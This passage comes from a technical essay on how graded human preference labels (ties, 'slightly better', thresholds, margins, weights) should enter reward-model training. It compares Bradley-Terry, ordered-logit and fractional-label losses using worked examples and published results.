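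The limit on influence matters for public websites, where people often click the wrong button, but it is loose. With a prior variance of 1, most scores lie between −2 and 2 before any data arrive, yet the limit allows a shift of up to about 5.7. A smaller variance tightens the limit but also pulls every score towards zero. Monotonicity has a drawback too, because a contributor can always promote an item by exaggerating.

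Tournesol, a platform where volunteers compare videos to decide which ones a recommendation system should show more often, uses a model from this family. The platform chose a scale with 21 levels as a compromise between precision and a manageable number of options. In simulations with 500 items, the error of the estimated scores fell as the number of levels rose, and approached the error with a continuous scale. The simulations generated answers with this family of models, so they don't show that people answer this way. Tournesol estimates scores for each contributor separately, so the average label in its model describes how one person would answer. The model doesn't equate this average with the share of people who prefer a video.

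These guarantees apply when every item has its own freely adjustable score, but such a model cannot score an item that nobody has compared. A reward model has to score new responses, so it computes all its scores from shared parameters. *Generalizing while preserving monotonicity in comparison-based preference learning models* (Fageot, Blanchard and colleagues, 2025) identifies conditions under which a linear model can score new items and stay monotone, but its experiments show that monotonicity is far from guaranteed. For language models trained with a Bradley-Terry loss, *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment* (2025) finds no general guarantee of monotonicity. Changing a label from "slightly better" to "better" could therefore lower the score of the preferred response.

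## Models in which labels mark thresholds on a strength scale

The voting model treats an annotator as someone who polls a few other people before answering. In threshold models, also known as cumulative-link models, the annotator feels some strength of preference, and the label indicates which range that strength falls in.

### From a feeling to a label

For a pair with reward difference s, the strength that a randomly drawn person feels is

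strength = s + noise

A positive strength favours the first response and a negative one favours the second. The noise covers differences between people and one person's changes of mind. In the usual version, the noise follows a logistic distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of about 1.8, so it falls below x with probability σ(x). A person made to choose picks the first response if the strength is above zero, which happens with probability σ(s). So p = σ(s), and the Bradley-Terry model still holds.

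Cut-points on the strength scale turn the feeling into a label. If a label covers the strengths between a and b, then

P(label) = σ(s − a) − σ(s − b)

This is the ordered-logit formula. The lowest label has no lower limit, so its first term is 1, and the highest has no upper limit, so its second term is 0.

A three-label form needs two cut-points. Suppose they are −1 and 1, so that people answer "same" when the strength lies between them. For the running pair, with p = 0.8 and s = 1.39, 59.5% of people answer "better", 32.0% "same" and 8.4% "worse". Rao and Kupper proposed this three-label model in 1967, three years before Davidson's model of ties.

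Agresti (1992), in *Analysis of Ordinal Paired Comparison Data*, adapted the threshold model to any number of labels and fitted it to an experiment from the 1950s. Thirty secretaries had compared five brands of typewriter ribbon, two at a time, on a seven-label scale with strong, moderate and mild preferences in each direction and "no preference" in the middle. If the order of the two ribbons makes no difference, the cut-points must be symmetric around zero, and the estimates were ±0.37, ±0.83 and ±2.40. "Mild" covers a range 0.46 wide, while "moderate" covers 1.57. For two equally good ribbons, the fitted model predicts "moderate" 44% of the time and "mild" 21%.

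The model strongly assumes that the noise has the same spread for every pair, so the share of people who prefer a response determines how strongly they prefer it. With the ribbon cut-points, if 99% of people prefer one item, 90% of all people must prefer it strongly. This is wrong for two responses that are identical except for a typing error, since nearly everyone prefers the clean one but only slightly. It is also wrong for a refusal that divides people into two strongly opposed camps, since at p = 0.5 the same cut-points allow only 8% of people to feel strongly on each side.

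### Why the average label can't equal p

Liu and colleagues need the average label value to equal p for every pair. Under the threshold model we can calculate that average exactly. Call the label values v₁, v₂ and so on, from lowest to highest, and the cut-points between them c₁, c₂ and so on. Start with the lowest value and add the gap to the next one each time the strength passes a cut-point. The strength passes cⱼ with probability σ(s − cⱼ), so

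E[Z | s] = v₁ + Σ (vⱼ₊₁ − vⱼ) σ(s − cⱼ)

When the values run from 0 to 1, v₁ is zero and the gaps add up to 1. The average label is then a weighted average of sigmoids, each shifted by a cut-point. The unbiasedness condition requires this average to equal the unshifted σ(s).

The two can agree for every s only if all the cut-points are zero. To see why, write wⱼ for the gaps. When s is very large, 1 − σ(s − c) is almost exactly e^c × e^(−s), so agreement requires

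Σ wⱼ e^(cⱼ) = 1

When s is very negative, the same argument gives

Σ wⱼ e^(−cⱼ) = 1

Adding the two lines gives Σ wⱼ (e^(cⱼ) + e^(−cⱼ)) = 2. The weights add up to 1, and e^c + e^(−c) equals 2 at c = 0 and is larger everywhere else, so every cut-point has to be zero. The middle labels would then cover no strengths, and nobody would use them. Label values that don't run from 0 to 1 can't satisfy the condition either, because as s grows, the average approaches the highest value and p approaches 1. The threshold model and the unbiasedness condition therefore can't both hold exactly on a form with more than two labels in use.

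With values of 0, 0.5 and 1 and cut-points at −1 and 1, the mismatch looks like this:

| p | "Better" | "Same" | "Worse" | Average label | Share of "same" who would pick the first response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 26.9% | 46.2% | 26.9% | 0.500 | 50% |
| 0.60 | 35.6% | 44.7% | 19.7% | 0.579 | 55% |
| 0.80 | 59.5% | 32.0% | 8.4% | 0.756 | 64% |
| 0.95 | 87.5% | 10.6% | 1.9% | 0.928 | 71% |
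| 0.99 | 97.3% | 2.3% | 0.4% | 0.985 | 73% |

The last column gives the reason. In this model, people who answer "same" still lean one way, and more of them lean towards the popular response, so counting each of them as half a vote for it is too low. No other single value for "same" would work for every pair, because the correct value is 0.64 for the running pair and 0.71 for a pair with p = 0.95.

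If annotators behave this way, a reward model trained with the fractional-label loss learns a difference of 1.13 for the running pair instead of 1.39. It still puts pairs in the right order, because the average label rises whenever s does. The scores also stay nearly consistent. If 80% of people prefer A to B and 80% prefer B to C, the two learned differences add up to 2.26 for A against C, while the labels for A against C imply a difference of 2.39.

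How much this matters depends on how far the cut-points are from zero. Cattelan (2012), in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, reanalysed a survey in which 303 students in Vienna compared six foreign universities and answered "no preference" about 11% of the time. Counting those answers as half a vote for each side gave nearly the same strengths as fitting a threshold model (with normal instead of logistic noise). London scored 0.982 with half votes and 0.998 with the threshold model, Paris scored 0.561 and 0.566, and the ranking didn't change. Cattelan warns that the results can differ when "no preference" is common.

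The average label matches the share less closely in the ribbon data, which have seven labels and wide cut-points. When the secretaries compared the best ribbon with the worst, 26 preferred the best, one preferred the worst and three had no preference. Splitting the three evenly gives the best ribbon a share of 0.92. If the seven labels are given evenly spaced values from 0 to 1, the average label is 0.84. The fitted threshold model has a gap of about the same size, with a share of 0.87 and an average label of 0.80. However, the shares here come from the graded answers, since nobody asked the secretaries to make a forced choice as well.

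### Ties in language-model training

Several groups have brought Rao and Kupper's model into language-model training. Guo, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *TODO*, combined it with direct preference optimisation (DPO). With cut-points at −c and c, a pair with a clear winner has the loss −ln σ(s − c), where s is the winner's lead. A tied pair has the loss

−ln [σ(s + c) − σ(s − c)]

which is lowest at s = 0. A tie therefore pulls the two responses together, as a label of 0.5 does in the fractional-label loss.

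The pull has a simple form for any label. If the label covers strengths from a to b, the slope of its loss is σ(s − a) + σ(s − b) − 1. For a middle label this is zero halfway between a and b, so "slightly better" with cut-points at 1 and 3 would pull s towards 2. The top label has no such resting place and always pushes s up. The slopes for the running pair, with the reward difference already correct, are:

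| Label | Threshold model, cut-points −1 and 1 | Fractional-label loss |
|---|---|---|
| Better | −0.40 | −0.20 |
| Same | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| Worse | 0.92 | 0.80 |

Guo and colleagues trained versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on 20,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset with quality scores from GPT-4. They counted two responses as tied if their scores were equal, and varied the share of ties from 0% to 30%. They report that TODO predicted preferences more accurately than DPO on 1,500 held-out pairs without ties and on RewardBench.

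TODO also did better than DPO on ordinary binary data. With no ties in the data, the method is DPO with a fixed margin of c added to the loss, so that part of the gain must come from the margin. The experiment provides little evidence of how people use a "same" option, because the ties came from a language model's scores.

Two papers from 2024 used preference models that allow ties. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) found that a Bradley-Terry model with ties clearly outperformed the standard Bradley-Terry model on synthetic data labelled by open-source language models. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) incorporated Rao and Kupper's model and Davidson's model into DPO.

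### Learning the cut-points along with the rewards

Guo and colleagues set c to 0.5 by hand, whereas Afsharrad and colleagues learn the cut-points from the labels while training the reward model. They use HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, whose labels have seven levels, from −3 to 3, so they need six cut-points.

In the symmetric version, the cut-points on the negative side mirror those on the positive side, so the model learns only three numbers. The asymmetric version learns all six, in case people are, for example, more cautious about strongly praising a response than about condemning it. The symmetric version scored higher in 10 of 12 benchmark comparisons. Afsharrad and colleagues interpret this as a sign that human preferences are symmetric, but having fewer parameters to fit could also explain the result.

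They also test an "all-threshold" loss, which doesn't come from a probability model of labels. It treats each cut-point as a separate yes/no question, namely whether the label lies above it, applies the ordinary binary loss to s − cⱼ, and adds up the results. For m evenly spaced labels, the slope of this loss is

(m − 1) × (E[Z | s] − Z)

where E[Z | s] is the average label that the threshold model predicts. If every cut-point is zero, the all-threshold loss is exactly m − 1 times the fractional-label loss. The two methods are therefore closer than the dispute between their authors suggests. (As printed, the formula in the paper gives "same" and the weakest preference for the first response identical targets. This is probably a slip in the indexing, since the paper's likelihood formula keeps them apart.)

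When rewards and cut-points are learned together, there can be no finite best solution. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that this happens if every training pair has a reward difference inside the correct interval. Doubling all the rewards and cut-points then lowers the loss, and repeated doubling brings it toward zero.

The theorem depends on the training data being perfectly ordered. If two people give the same pair different labels, no reward difference can lie in both labels' intervals, and the proof shows that the loss from a misplaced pair grows in proportion to the scale. For the running pair, where people give all three labels, the best solution is finite, with s at 1.39 and the cut-points at −1 and 1. The reward model in the paper's training-set test also fell well short of perfect ordering, placing only 60.2% of its HelpSteer2 training pairs at the exact level.

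In practice, most training pairs have a single label, so a large network can approach a perfect ordering by memorising the labels. In a run on HelpSteer3, the cut-points and rewards kept growing throughout training. A penalty of λ times the sum of the squared cut-points limits the growth of both.

This penalty shrinks the rewards along with the cut-points, which makes estimates of p less accurate. If the loss is an average over labels and every pair is like the running example, even λ = 0.1 moves the best solution from s = 1.39 to about 1.11 and lowers the prediction from 0.80 to 0.75. Afsharrad and colleagues found that the best λ ranged from 0.1 to 5, depending on the model and dataset. Their benchmarks test only which response scores higher, so they wouldn't detect this shrinkage.

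### Benchmark results

Afsharrad and colleagues trained three language models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on each dataset. They compared their methods with three heuristics: a margin that grows with preference strength, a loss scaled by preference strength, and "soft labels" (the fractional-label loss with hand-picked values). The table gives accuracy for the symmetric likelihood version and the best heuristic in each setting. RM-Bench, like RewardBench, tests whether a reward model scores the better response higher.

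| Training data and model | RewardBench, symmetric | RewardBench, best heuristic | RM-Bench, symmetric | RM-Bench, best heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, Llama | 84.3% | 80.2% (margin) | 65.1% | 65.7% (margin) |
| HelpSteer2, Mistral | 77.9% | 80.0% (scaled) | 64.7% | 63.0% (scaled) |
| HelpSteer2, Zephyr | 76.8% | 80.7% (soft) | 63.7% | 62.7% (soft) |
| HelpSteer3, Llama | 80.7% | 80.5% (soft) | 67.6% | 67.3% (scaled) |
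| HelpSteer3, Mistral | 74.9% | 75.6% (scaled) | 60.1% | 62.0% (margin) |
| HelpSteer3, Zephyr | 76.4% | 73.0% (scaled) | 61.5% | 60.9% (margin) |

The symmetric version beats all three heuristics in three of six settings on RewardBench and four of six on RM-Bench. Its average over the six settings is higher than each heuristic's, by 1.7 to 4.7 points on RewardBench and 1.0 to 3.9 points on RM-Bench. Soft labels have the lowest average on both benchmarks.

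Each number comes from a single training run, so the smaller gaps are hard to interpret. In the paper's experiments with noisy labels, five models trained with between 0% and 100% of labels shifted by one level scored 84.3%, 82.8%, 82.9%, 80.8% and 84.6% on RewardBench. The model with the most corrupted labels did best, so much of that four-point spread is presumably chance. Only two gaps in the table's RewardBench columns are larger than that, and only slightly.

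### How well the model predicts strength

A threshold model also predicts the label itself, which a benchmark of winners and losers doesn't test. The main text of the paper reports that the symmetric version predicts the exact level about 55% of the time and comes within one level about 85% of the time. According to the appendix, those figures come from validation data for HelpSteer3. The paper's table for the HelpSteer2 test set gives 29.7% and 72.5%. Guessing at random among seven levels would be exactly right 14% of the time, so 29.7% shows modest skill. Coming within one level is easier, because HelpSteer2's labels cluster around zero and a model that always answers 0 is within one level of every label of −1, 0 or 1. The paper doesn't report how well such a constant guess would do.

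Afsharrad and colleagues argue that developers have to learn the cut-points jointly with the rewards, and can't just add them afterwards. They trained reward models with the three heuristics, froze them and then fitted cut-points:

| Method | Exact level, training set | Exact level, test set | Within one level, test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric, learned jointly | 60.2% | 29.7% | 72.5% |
| Margin, cut-points added later | 29.2% | 16.1% | 48.7% |
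| Soft labels, cut-points added later | 14.7% | 12.9% | 47.8% |
| Scaled, cut-points added later | 27.2% | 10.9% | 37.1% |

Two of the three heuristics do worse than random guessing on the test set, which suggests a problem with the procedure. The researchers fitted the later cut-points to the same pairs they had used to train the reward models. A model that has partly memorised those pairs gives them unusually large reward differences, so the cut-points may be too far apart for new pairs. Fitting the cut-points to held-out pairs would have been a fairer test.

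In the paper's RewardBench tests, a plain Bradley-Terry model trained on HelpSteer2 ranked the wrong response first 433 times, compared with 282 times for the symmetric version. The plain model's errors were also much larger. When it was wrong, it scored the worse response 3.83 points above the better one on average, compared with 0.50 points for the symmetric version. The largest errors were about 20 points for the plain model and about 2.5 for the symmetric version.

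The drop from 433 errors to 282 is informative because, unlike the drop in error size, it doesn't depend on the scale of the rewards. The penalty keeps the symmetric version's rewards small, but the plain model has no comparable limit. Dividing all of the plain model's scores by 7.6 would leave every ranking unchanged but reduce its mean error to 0.50 and its largest to about 2.6. Nearly all of the difference in error size could therefore come from the scale. To show that the symmetric version is less confident when it's wrong, the researchers would have to compare the size of its errors with its margins on the pairs it ranks correctly.

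Their noise experiments are also easy to over-interpret. To test what they call systematic shift noise, they moved labels up or down one level with equal probability. Accuracy barely changed, even when they moved every label. But these shifts mostly cancel out, unlike those of an annotator who always exaggerates. They also can't reverse a stated preference, because a label of 1 can become 0 or 2 but never −1. Replacing labels with random ones reduced accuracy more. The paper describes performance with a quarter of the labels replaced as matching the clean baseline, which is true on RM-Bench (65.5% against 65.4%). But on RewardBench, accuracy fell from 84.3% to 80.4%, and to 75.7% with half the labels replaced.

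### The dispute over extra parameters

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) reject Rao and Kupper's model. They argue that a reward model doesn't need a tie parameter, that the parameter is hard to tune, and that a five-label version would need more such parameters. Afsharrad and colleagues instead object to fractional labels, arguing that the values are hand-picked and aren't based on a model of how people answer.

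The complaint about tuning is weak for ties. Guo and colleagues found that any value of c between about 0.1 and 0.8 worked about equally well, although the predicted share of ties among equally good pairs rises from 5% to 38% over that range. Extra labels also add few parameters, since a symmetric model needs only two cut-points for five labels and three for seven, and can learn them from data. Learning the cut-points avoids setting them by hand, but Afsharrad and colleagues still had to tune λ and a separate learning rate for the cut-points. With a weak penalty, the cut-points also jumped suddenly during training, and they excluded the checkpoints saved during those jumps.

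Liu and colleagues are right that a reward model can rank responses without the parameters, since the average label rises with s under either account. But a developer who wants to recover p needs them if people do answer by thresholds, because the fractional-label loss then gives a biased estimate of p that more data won't correct.

Fractional labels do have such a model, the voting model, if their values are evenly spaced. The threshold model is more specific than the unbiasedness condition, so it can be wrong in more ways. It can't describe the divisive refusal, which the condition allows. Neither fits the typing error, because if everyone answers "slightly better" and that label is worth 0.75, the average label is far below p.

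Neither approach clearly fits existing data better. Agresti compared the threshold model with the adjacent-categories model, in which labels count as scores, on data from the ribbon experiment. The measure of misfit was 49.8 for the threshold model and 48.2 for the adjacent-categories model, and the expected value for a correct model was about 53. About 300 answers from 30 people weren't enough to tell the two apart.

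Answers about a single pair can't distinguish the two models. Of the hundred people, 70 answered "better", 20 "same" and 10 "worse". Counting each "same" as half a vote gives p = 0.80. A threshold model with cut-points at −0.67 and 0.67 reproduces these answers exactly, with s = 1.52 and p = 0.82. The estimates differ because the threshold model implies that 12 of the 20 people who answered "same" would pick the first response, while the half-vote count implies 10.

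## Which number each label should carry

Before training on fractional labels, a developer has to choose a number for "slightly better". Liu and colleagues alone use four values for it. Apple's 2024 edition of *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* confirms the scale that Afsharrad and colleagues attribute to the company: 0.95 for "significantly better", 0.85 for "better", 0.75 for "slightly better" and 0.65 for "negligibly better".

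| Where the value appears | "Slightly better" | Reward difference if everyone gives this label |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues' summary for lay readers | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Their conclusion, as an example | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Their proposed guideline for annotators | 0.75 | 1.10 |
| Their experiments | 0.80 | 1.39 |
| Apple's reward model | 0.75 | 1.10 |

The annotators' answers are the same in every row of the table, but the largest reward difference is more than three times the smallest. Apple calls its numbers a hyperparameter, a setting the developer picks, and requires only that stronger labels get higher values.

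### When annotators report their own preference

Suppose annotators answer for themselves, and anyone who calls a response "better" or "slightly better" would also pick it if made to choose. People who answer "same" split evenly. On the five-label form, let "slightly better" be worth v and "slightly worse" 1 − v. Subtracting the average label from p then gives

p − E[Z] = (1 − v) × [P(slightly better) − P(slightly worse)]

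The average label equals p only if v = 1 or equal numbers of people answer "slightly better" and "slightly worse". Among the earlier 200 people, 30% answered "slightly better" and 10% "slightly worse", so with v = 0.75 their average label is 0.05 below p. Setting v to 1 removes the difference, but it gives "slightly better" the same number as "better", so the labels no longer record how strong the preference was.

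On Apple's scale, even the strongest label counts as less than a full vote. Suppose 80 people prefer the first response and 20 prefer the second. The average is 0.77 if everyone answers "significantly better" for their side and 0.65 if everyone answers "slightly better", even though 80% prefer the first response in both cases.

A value such as 0.75 is easier to justify if annotators estimate what other people would choose.

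### A guideline that changes the question

Liu and colleagues propose asking annotators to estimate the share of people who prefer a response. They consider the values 0, 0.5 and 1 natural for a three-label form, but find it less clear that "slightly better" should be worth 0.75 on a five-label form. They therefore suggest telling annotators in the instructions that "slightly better" means 75% of the population think the first response is better, and "slightly worse" means 25% do. The developer could then use 0.75 and 0.25 directly in the loss.

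Annotators now have to estimate what share of people would prefer a response, instead of reporting their own preference. Someone who prefers the second response should still answer "slightly better" for the first if they think three quarters of people would choose it. If two responses differ only by a typing error, the right answer for the one without the error changes from "slightly better" to "better", because nearly everyone would choose it.

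Telling people what a label means doesn't make their estimates right on average, and the paper's simulations don't test how people would respond to the guideline.

### Unbiased labels and calibrated labels

"Slightly better means 75%" can describe two different properties of the labels:

- Labels are unbiased if they meet the unbiasedness condition, E[Z | pair] = p.
- Labels are calibrated if, among all the pairs that receive a given label, the average p equals the label's value. In symbols, E[p | Z = z] = z.

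The guideline describes calibration, since it specifies what p should be when the label is "slightly better", but training with the fractional-label loss requires unbiased labels.

In a simple dataset, half the pairs have p = 0.9, the other half have p = 0.1, and annotators answer only "better" or "worse". Nine in ten "better" answers come from pairs with p = 0.9, and one in ten from pairs with p = 0.1. The calibrated value for "better" is the average p among pairs labeled "better", which is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The calibrated value for "worse" is 0.18.

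A pair with p = 0.9 gets the label 0.82 nine times in ten and 0.18 otherwise, so its average label is 0.756. A model trained on these labels learns a reward difference of 1.13 instead of the correct 2.20.

| Labels | "Better" | "Worse" | Average label where p = 0.9 | Variance across the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 1 | 0 | 0.900 | 0.250 |
| Exact p | – | – | 0.900 | 0.160 |
| Calibrated | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.756 | 0.102 |

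The order of the variances is no accident. When we sort any set of numbers into groups, their total variance is the variance of the group averages plus the average variance within the groups. If we group unbiased labels by pair, the group averages are the values of p, so

Var(Z) = Var(p) + average variance of Z within a pair

If the labels are calibrated, we can instead group the values of p by label. The group averages are then the label values, so

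Var(p) = Var(Z) + average variance of p within a label

Unbiased labels therefore vary at least as much as p, and calibrated labels vary at most as much as p. If labels are both unbiased and calibrated, the two variances are equal and both added terms are zero. The labels for a given pair then don't vary, and since they average to p, each must equal p. A form with five labels can't meet this condition for pairs whose p is 0.6 or 0.83.

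Calibrated values also depend on which pairs are in the dataset. If the responses become more alike, so that half the pairs have p = 0.6 and half have p = 0.4, the calibrated value of "better" falls from 0.82 to 0.52, although annotators use the form exactly as before. The unbiased values are still 1 and 0. Training on the calibrated values, 0.52 and 0.48, gives 0.504 for a pair with p = 0.6, which is almost no preference.

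Averaging votes, as *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* suggests, gives labels that are unbiased but not calibrated. Suppose four people vote on each pair in the dataset of 0.9s and 0.1s. When three of the four choose the first response, the label is 0.75, but the average p of such pairs is 0.89. When all four choose it, the label is 1 and the average p is 0.90. Changing the labels to match those averages would make them biased.

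Calibrated values are still better for judging one pair from one label. In the original dataset, guessing p as 0.82 or 0.18 gives a mean squared error of 0.058, compared with 0.09 for guessing 1 or 0. The calibrated guess is more accurate because it is already shifted towards the dataset's average. Averaging these guesses in training as though they were raw observations causes problems.

### An annotator who knows the answer

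Annotators can be biased even when they know p exactly. An annotator who knows that p = 0.6 and picks the label with the closest value will always choose "same" (0.5) on both the three-label form and the evenly spaced five-label form. If every annotator does this, the average label is 0.5, and training gives the two responses equal scores when their rewards should differ by 0.41.

Under nearest-values labelling on the five-label form, annotators would choose at random, with a 40% chance of "slightly better" and a 60% chance of "same". The proposed guideline doesn't require this.

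Yet this annotator follows the guideline as well as anyone could. If p is evenly spread across the dataset, the pairs they call "slightly better" have a p between 0.625 and 0.875, which averages 0.75. The label is perfectly calibrated. (The labels at the ends are slightly off, because "better" covers 0.875 to 1 and those pairs average 0.94.)

Less accurate annotators can produce a more accurate average label. Suppose their guesses about this pair are spread evenly from 0.475 to 0.725. The 40% above 0.625 round up to 0.75 and the rest round down to 0.5, so the average label is exactly 0.6. If training narrowed the guesses to between 0.55 and 0.65, only 25% would round up, and the average would fall to 0.5625. Training annotators to estimate p more consistently could therefore increase the bias.

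### Asking a second person

A developer can measure a label's calibrated value without knowing p for any pair. The developer takes every pair that one annotator called "slightly better" and, for each pair, asks a second, randomly chosen person to pick a response. The share of these people who agree with the label is an estimate of the average p for those pairs.

The repeat judgments in the memory study are a small version of this test, in which the same participant, rather than a second person, gave the second judgment. The agreement rates of 58.6% for "slightly better" and 73.9% for "much better" are rough estimates of the calibrated values for one person's changing preferences. They are slightly too low if some of the other answers were ties. Agreement between different people could well be lower.

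Larger datasets would allow the same calculation for a population. Zhang and colleagues released the individual annotations for MultiPref and HelpSteer2, previously available only in aggregated form. For each "slightly better" in MultiPref, a developer could count how many of the other three annotators preferred the same response, counting ties as half. This would replace a guess such as 0.75 with a measured value, but that value would be calibrated and therefore wrong for the fractional-label loss.

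Overall agreement in these datasets is modest. The researchers measure it with weighted kappa, which is 0 when annotators agree no more than by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly, and which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Zhang and colleagues report 0.268 for MultiPref. Wang and colleagues report 0.489 for the graded preferences in HelpSteer2 before filtering. NVIDIA's filtering raises this to 0.878 by selecting answers that agree, so the higher figure is weak evidence of how consistently people use the labels.

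Strong labels don't guarantee consensus either. In 11% of MultiPref pairs, at least one annotator called the first response significantly better while another said the same of the second. Zhang and colleagues examined samples of disagreements and found that most came from taste or an ambiguous request, not mistakes. One user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two responses were 356 and 53 words long. Someone who hates long answers and someone who wants detail can both feel strongly about this pair, even if neither person's preference is a good guide to the population's.

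### What the grades mean to annotators

The HelpSteer2 instructions, which Wang and colleagues reproduce, reserve "slightly better" for responses that are equally correct and follow the request equally well. In both these instructions and the HelpSteer3 guidelines, the label covers minor flaws and matters of taste, so it doesn't correspond to any one share of people who prefer the response.

"Much better" has a clearer meaning. It can mean, for example, that one answer is correct and the other isn't. In a sample pair, the user asked for a list with lower-case markers starting from "d". One response used capitals and wrongly claimed that respiration releases oxygen. Most people who notice these errors would probably choose the other response, but people who don't check the facts might not.

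Annotators seem to use preference strength as a measure of quality. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between the averaged preference and the difference in the two responses' helpfulness ratings. Of the strong preferences, 93.4% came with a gap of three or four points on the five-point helpfulness scale, and 58.0% of slight preferences came with a gap of one point. The same annotators gave both the preferences and the ratings, so part of the correlation may reflect their wish to be consistent.

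Weak labels may also depend more than strong ones on the order of the responses. In HelpSteer2, annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. They rated the second response "slightly better" in 18.5% of pairs and the first in 14.8%, which accounts for 3.7 points of the 5.1-point gap. Annotators may favour the response they read last when they see little difference, but stronger language models may also have written more of the second responses.

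Another clue is how often a trained reward model picks the same response as the annotator. Meta measured this for the two reward models it built for Llama 2, one for helpfulness and one for safety, each tested on its own kind of data:

| Label | Apple's value | Helpfulness model agrees | Safety model agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 0.95 | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 0.85 | 67.5% | 76.3% |
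| Slightly better | 0.75 | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better (or unsure, on Meta's form) | 0.65 | 54.7% | 55.3% |

Both columns follow the order of Apple's values, so stronger labels are easier to predict. All the percentages are lower than Apple's numbers, but they can't replace agreement rates from a second annotator. A reward model's mistakes reduce agreement, while a model that always chose the majority's favourite would usually agree with annotators more often than a random person does. The gap between 80.7% and 94.3% for the same label suggests that a scale fitted to one kind of prompt may not suit another.

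Annotators would also struggle to follow the 75% guideline accurately because people tend to overestimate how many others share their opinions, a bias psychologists call the false consensus effect. Suppose the 80 people who favour the first response of the running pair estimate its support at 90%, and the 20 who favour the second estimate the first's support at 70%. The average estimate is 86% instead of 80%. Cautious annotators who keep their estimates near 50% would push the average the other way. These errors could cancel, but it would be a coincidence if they did for every pair.

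### Using strength as a margin

Some developers avoid the problem by never turning strength into a probability. The loss Meta used for Llama 2 keeps the label binary and adds a margin, m, that depends on the strength of the preference. If s is the preferred response's lead, the loss is

−ln σ(s − m)

Meta tried margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for its four strengths of preference, from "significantly better" down, and a smaller set of 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. With a margin of 3, scoring the preferred response three points higher gives the same loss as a tie does in the ordinary loss function, so training pushes the scores further apart.

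This also changes the probability the model learns. Suppose every label for the running pair has a margin of 1. The expected loss is

−0.8 ln σ(s − 1) − 0.2 ln σ(−s − 1)

Its slope is zero where 0.8 σ(1 − s) = 0.2 σ(1 + s). Writing x for e^s turns this into

x² − 3ex − 4 = 0

The positive solution is x = 8.62, which gives s = 2.15 and a fitted probability of 0.896. A constant margin of 1 therefore moves the prediction from 0.80 to about 0.90. Larger margins move it further:

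| Margin on every label | Fitted probability if p = 0.5 | If p = 0.6 | If p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.98 |

If the margin is the same for all labels, the developer can undo the distortion, because

p/(1 − p) = x(x + e^m) / (1 + xe^m)

When margins depend on strength, the fitted score also depends on which people gave which labels, and the score alone no longer determines p.

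Meta observed a similar effect in practice, where the margin, especially a large one, made reward scores more extreme and split them into two clusters. Meta noted that reinforcement learning can be sensitive to such changes and called for more work on calibrating rewards. Average accuracy on helpfulness data rose only slightly, from 62.5% without a margin to 63.0% with the small one and 62.9% with the large one. The large margin helped most on "significantly better" pairs, where accuracy rose from 79.1% to 80.7%, but it slightly reduced accuracy on the closest pairs.

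### Using strength as a weight

The scaled loss from HelpSteer2 instead gives "slightly better" a weight of 1, "better" 2 and "much better" 3, which Wang and colleagues compare to showing the model a strongly preferred pair several times. If w₁ is the average weight of the labels favouring the first response and w₂ the average weight of those favouring the second, the fitted probability is

p w₁ / [p w₁ + (1 − p) w₂]

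This equals p if both sides feel equally strongly on average. If the 80 people who favour the first response in the running example all answer "slightly better" and the other 20 answer "much better" for the second, the result is 80/140, or 0.57. A developer might want strong feelings to count for more, but the model then no longer estimates the share of people who prefer a response.

Suppose instead that both sides divide evenly between the two strengths. For the running pair, 40 people answer "better", 40 "slightly better", 10 "slightly worse" and 10 "worse". The losses give quite different results:

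| Loss | Number for a stronger label | Number for a weaker label | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary, strength ignored | 1 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Fractional labels | 1 | 0.75 | 0.725 |
| Margin | 2 | 1 | 0.94 |
| Scaled | 2 | 1 | 0.80 |

The scaled loss is correct in this example because people on both sides use the strengths in the same proportions. The fractional-label loss underestimates p because more people answer "slightly better" than "slightly worse". The margin loss overestimates p.

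In Wang and colleagues' own comparison, the scaled loss scored 92.7% on RewardBench, while the margin loss and the ordinary loss both scored 91.5%. They chose which saved version of each model to use by its RewardBench score, so these figures are probably somewhat too high. Apple reported, without figures, that its fractional labels worked better than Llama 2's margin. But fractional labels had the lowest average in Afsharrad and colleagues' tests. These rankings don't show which loss learns p, because estimates of 0.725, 0.80 and 0.94 all put the same response first.

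## When the average label differs from the share who prefer a response

Losses that treat preference strength differently can rank the same two responses in opposite orders. Suppose 60 of 100 people find response A slightly better and the other 40 find response B clearly better. If labels run from 0 (B is clearly better) to 1 (A is clearly better) in steps of 0.25, the average label is 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.45, while the share who prefer A is 0.60.

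| What the developer trains on | Fitted probability for A | Reward difference |
|---|---|---|
| Direction only | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Fractional labels | 0.45 | −0.20 |
| Scaled loss, weight 1 for slight and 3 for clear | 0.33 | −0.69 |

Under the scaled loss, B gets 120 of the 180 weighted votes. A developer who records only which response each annotator preferred trains the language model towards A, while one who uses the strengths in either way trains it towards B. The unbiasedness condition fails for this pair even though every annotator followed the instructions.

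Which response wins depends on how much a clear preference counts relative to a slight one. A slight preference for A (0.75) is 0.25 from the midpoint and a clear preference for B (0) is 0.5 from it, so one clear preference cancels two slight ones. A wins only if a clear preference counts for less than 1.5 slight ones, which requires a value above 0.83 for "slightly better". On Apple's scale, the average label is 0.51 if B's supporters answer "better" and 0.47 if they answer "significantly better".

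A reversal can happen only when the majority is fairly small. If everyone in the majority has a slight preference and everyone in the minority has a clear one, fractional labels favour the minority's response when the majority is below two thirds, and the scaled loss does so when it is below three quarters. The majority in the running example is 80%, so neither method produces a reversal there.

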